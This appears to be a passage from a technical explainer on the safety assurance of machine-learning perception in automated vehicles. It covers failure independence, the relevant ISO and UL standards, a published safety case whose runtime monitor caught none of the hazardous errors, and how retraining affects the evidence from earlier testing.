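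That multiplication is valid only if the systems fail independently. If 1% of one system's failures coincide with a failure of the other, they fail together 3 times in 10 million, 300 times the target. Testing each system separately can't reveal this overlap. Popov and Strigini recall that many engineers expected independently developed programs to fail independently, until experiments and theory showed otherwise. There is even less reason to assume independence when a shift detector reads the same frames as the perception module.

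Littlewood and Rushby (2011) instead pair a complex channel, for which engineers claim only a certain reliability, with one so simple that it may plausibly have no faults. The pair can fail only if the complex channel fails and the simple one contains a fault. If the complex channel fails once in 10,000 demands and there is a 1% chance that the simple one contains a fault, the chance that the pair fails on a given demand is at most one in a million. This bound holds even if the channels' failures aren't independent, as long as the complex channel is no more likely to fail when the simple one contains a fault.

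A learned shift detector can't be the simple channel, because it has missed shifts and raised false alarms in tests. A short program that stops the car when the radar detects an obstacle might qualify. But even a perfect program won't stop the car if the radar misses the obstacle, so the radar's error rate still has to be measured separately.

No affordable test can demonstrate the lowest failure rates, so structured arguments are the only way to support claims about those rates. Those arguments are only as strong as their evidence that failures are independent or that a component is perfect. When a camera and a detector share their input, that evidence is usually the weakest part of the argument.

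### What the standards ask for

ISO 26262, one of the four standards that matter most here, covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics. It rates each hazard by severity, exposure and controllability, and assigns an integrity level from A to D that determines how rigorous the development must be. A perception module that misses a cyclist in fog may not have malfunctioned in this sense. *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning* (Henriksson, 2023) reports that about two-thirds of the standard's software techniques for level D either don't apply to machine learning or need adapting.

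The other three are more relevant to shift detection. As Salako and Muhammad summarise them, ISO 21448 covers risks from functions that are inadequate even when nothing is broken, and calls for design, verification and validation measures and for activities during operation. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts both ISO standards to AI components and gives guidance on building safety claims for them. UL 4600 provides a structure for examining the evidence behind an autonomous product's safety claims.

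None of these summaries mentions a maximum miss rate, a maximum false-alarm rate or a minimum number of test episodes for a shift detector. Other accounts suggest that the standards leave such figures to the developer. Henriksson wrote in 2023 that ISO 21448 and the then unpublished ISO/PAS 8800 don't explain in detail how to evaluate safety measures for deep learning. Slides by Bondavalli (2024) list quantitative acceptance criteria among the open questions for ISO/PAS 8800. In 2025, after ISO/PAS 8800 was published, Abbaspour and colleagues described the existing standards as high-level guidance and proposed their own measurable requirements for datasets. A team should therefore expect to set and defend its own permitted rate, and should check the current edition of each standard before claiming to comply with it.

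The defence is usually a safety case, a structured argument with evidence for each claim. Hodge and colleagues note that it has to be approved before deployment and maintained as long as the system operates. It also has to show that the system will stay safe as its environment changes, which is one reason to include a shift detector.

### Detector measurements in a safety case

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) builds a safety case from measurements of a YOLOv5 object detector on BDD100K images. The researchers trained a monitor that groups images by weather, road type, time of day and image quality, and predicts for each group whether the detector is likely to miss an object. The monitor uses fuzzy rules, which let an image belong to a group to some degree. It sorted the images into ten groups and marked two as unreliable: certain dark,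 low-contrast city streets at night, and certain overcast city streets by day. The researchers excluded both from the operational design domain.

Their safety case concerns a stopped car ahead and multiplies three factors, much like the formula for undetected errors:

| Factor | Value |
|---|---|
| Missed object, per frame, in the permitted conditions | 0.23 |
| Stopped car ahead, per frame (one every 500 metres at 40 km/h) | 0.0022 |
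| Crash, given a missed stopped car | 1 |
| Result, per frame | 0.00051 |

At ten frames a second, this comes to about 18 crashes an hour. The figure is high because the researchers cautiously count every missed frame as a crash, although in their scenario the car crashes only after 14 missed frames in a row. If misses were independent from frame to frame and each stopped car offered one chance for such a run, the same data would give roughly one crash in 10 million hours. The actual rate depends on how strongly misses in neighbouring frames are correlated, which can't be measured from a collection of single images.

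The safety case contains no factor for the monitor's misses. It leaves out the two excluded groups on the assumption that another monitor will always stop the car from using the module in them. Without that assumption, the total would need another term, equal to how often the car enters the excluded conditions times the chance of a dangerous error there times the chance that the other monitor misses it.

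Salvi and colleagues tested their own monitor separately, within the permitted conditions. Its safety gain on hazardous errors was 0.0 and its residual hazard 0.00495, so it caught none of roughly a dozen such errors. The exact 95% lower bound on its miss rate is about 76%. Its availability cost of 0.03 was by far the lowest of the five monitors compared, but a monitor that never alarmed would have had the same safety gain and an availability cost of zero.

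Salvi and colleagues attribute the low gain to the permitted conditions, which leave little hazard to remove, and claim in their abstract that their monitor increases safety more than other monitors do. The hazard results don't support that claim. A monitor that alarmed at random caught about 40% of the hazardous errors, though it lowered availability by 0.43. The fuzzy rules may well be useful for deciding where the module should operate, but these measurements give no reason to think the monitor reduces undetected errors once the module is operating under those conditions.

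### From a bound to a decision

In the invented fog example, the bound of 1 in 100,000 hours is 100 times too high to meet a limit of 1 in 10 million hours. The team can close the gap in several ways.

| Decision | When it makes sense |
|---|---|
| Rely on the module | The upper bound on undetected dangerous errors is within the limit |
| Restrict the conditions | The vehicle can avoid at least 99 in 100 of the fog encounters |
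| Add an independent sensor | It fails in at most 1% of the cases that both module and detector get wrong |
| Test more | The results so far are compatible with a rate within the limit |
| Do not rely on the module | The lower bound is already above the limit, or the false alarms make the vehicle unusable |

Restricting the conditions may be the cheapest option, because the evidence can come from records instead of test drives. If the fleet stays parked whenever fog is forecast, the team can compare old forecasts with visibility records. If the forecasts predicted all of 299 independent fog events, the upper bound on the share they miss is 1%. But the fog they miss may be patchy and sudden, and the detector may also perform worst in that kind of fog. The team would then need q and m for unforecast fog rather than for fog in general.

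A radar added as an independent sensor saves tests only if the team has good reasons, such as the physics of the sensor, to believe that it works equally well in the cases where the camera and the detector fail. Otherwise, the team must test the radar in those cases, and showing that it fails in at most 1% of them again takes 299 successes. In the example, the module errs and the detector misses the error in at most 1% of foggy episodes, so collecting 299 such cases takes at least 29,900 foggy episodes, about as many as before.

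More testing helps only when a good detector has had too few trials. If the detector has missed 3 of 60 dangerous errors, the 95% lower bound on the miss rate m is about 1.4%, far above the 0.05% required. The team should then improve the score, or lower the threshold if the extra fallbacks would cause little enough disruption, and test again with new episodes.

If none of this works, the vehicle can still use the module where a person supervises it or where an error can't do serious harm, such as at walking speed on a closed site. This changes which errors count as dangerous, so the team has to estimate q again.

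### After retraining or a software update

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that tests support a reliability claim only for the version tested. A detector's test results also apply only to the version of the perception module it monitored, because retraining the module changes which errors it makes.

Improving a module can make the vehicle less safe. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Bondavalli and Strigini (2022) simulated a vehicle with a learned controller and a separate safety monitor. Training the controller further could make the monitor less effective, and in some cases the vehicle as a whole became less safe even though the controller became safer.

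In an invented example, the old module makes 200 dangerous errors in 1,000 foggy episodes, and the detector misses 10 of them. Retraining removes 120 errors that the detector used to catch and introduces 5 new ones that it misses.

| | Old module | New module |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous errors | 200 | 85 |
| Caught by the detector | 190 | 70 |
| Undetected | 10 | 15 |
| m | 5% | 18% |

The updated module makes fewer than half as many errors as before, but the number of undetected errors rises by half. Popov and Strigini conclude that an update is certain not to increase undetected failures only if it corrects some failures and introduces no new ones. Even if rerunning old recordings reveals no new errors, the update may still introduce errors elsewhere.

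How much of the old evidence survives depends on what the update changed:

| Change | Still valid | To measure again |
|---|---|---|
| Module retrained, detector scores raw images | false-alarm rate and overall miss rate for shifts | q and m |
| Module retrained, detector uses its features | exposure λ | everything else |
| Detector or threshold changed | λ and q | false alarms, misses and m |
| New region or season | possibly the results for each type of shift | λ, the mix of conditions and anything that differs within a type |

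Much of the remeasuring can use stored sensor data. The team runs the new module and detector on old recordings with the fallback switched off, which takes computing time but avoids waiting months for conditions such as fog. This works only for recordings that the developers didn't use to train the new module or tune the detector. Developers will be tempted to train on the most interesting failures, so the team should set some recordings aside before anyone looks at them.

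Bayesian methods can carry some confidence from one software version to the next. Zhao and colleagues extend theirs to pairs of error rates, before and after a change, so that an assessor can include a justified belief about how the two are related. A simpler method is to add up the doubts. If the assessor is 95% confident that the old version met the limit and 90% confident that the new one is no worse, the combined doubt is at most 15%, so confidence that the new version meets the limit is at least 85%. A second update with the same 10% doubt lowers that minimum to 75%. A team that updates its software every month will therefore soon need new tests, however good the original ones were.
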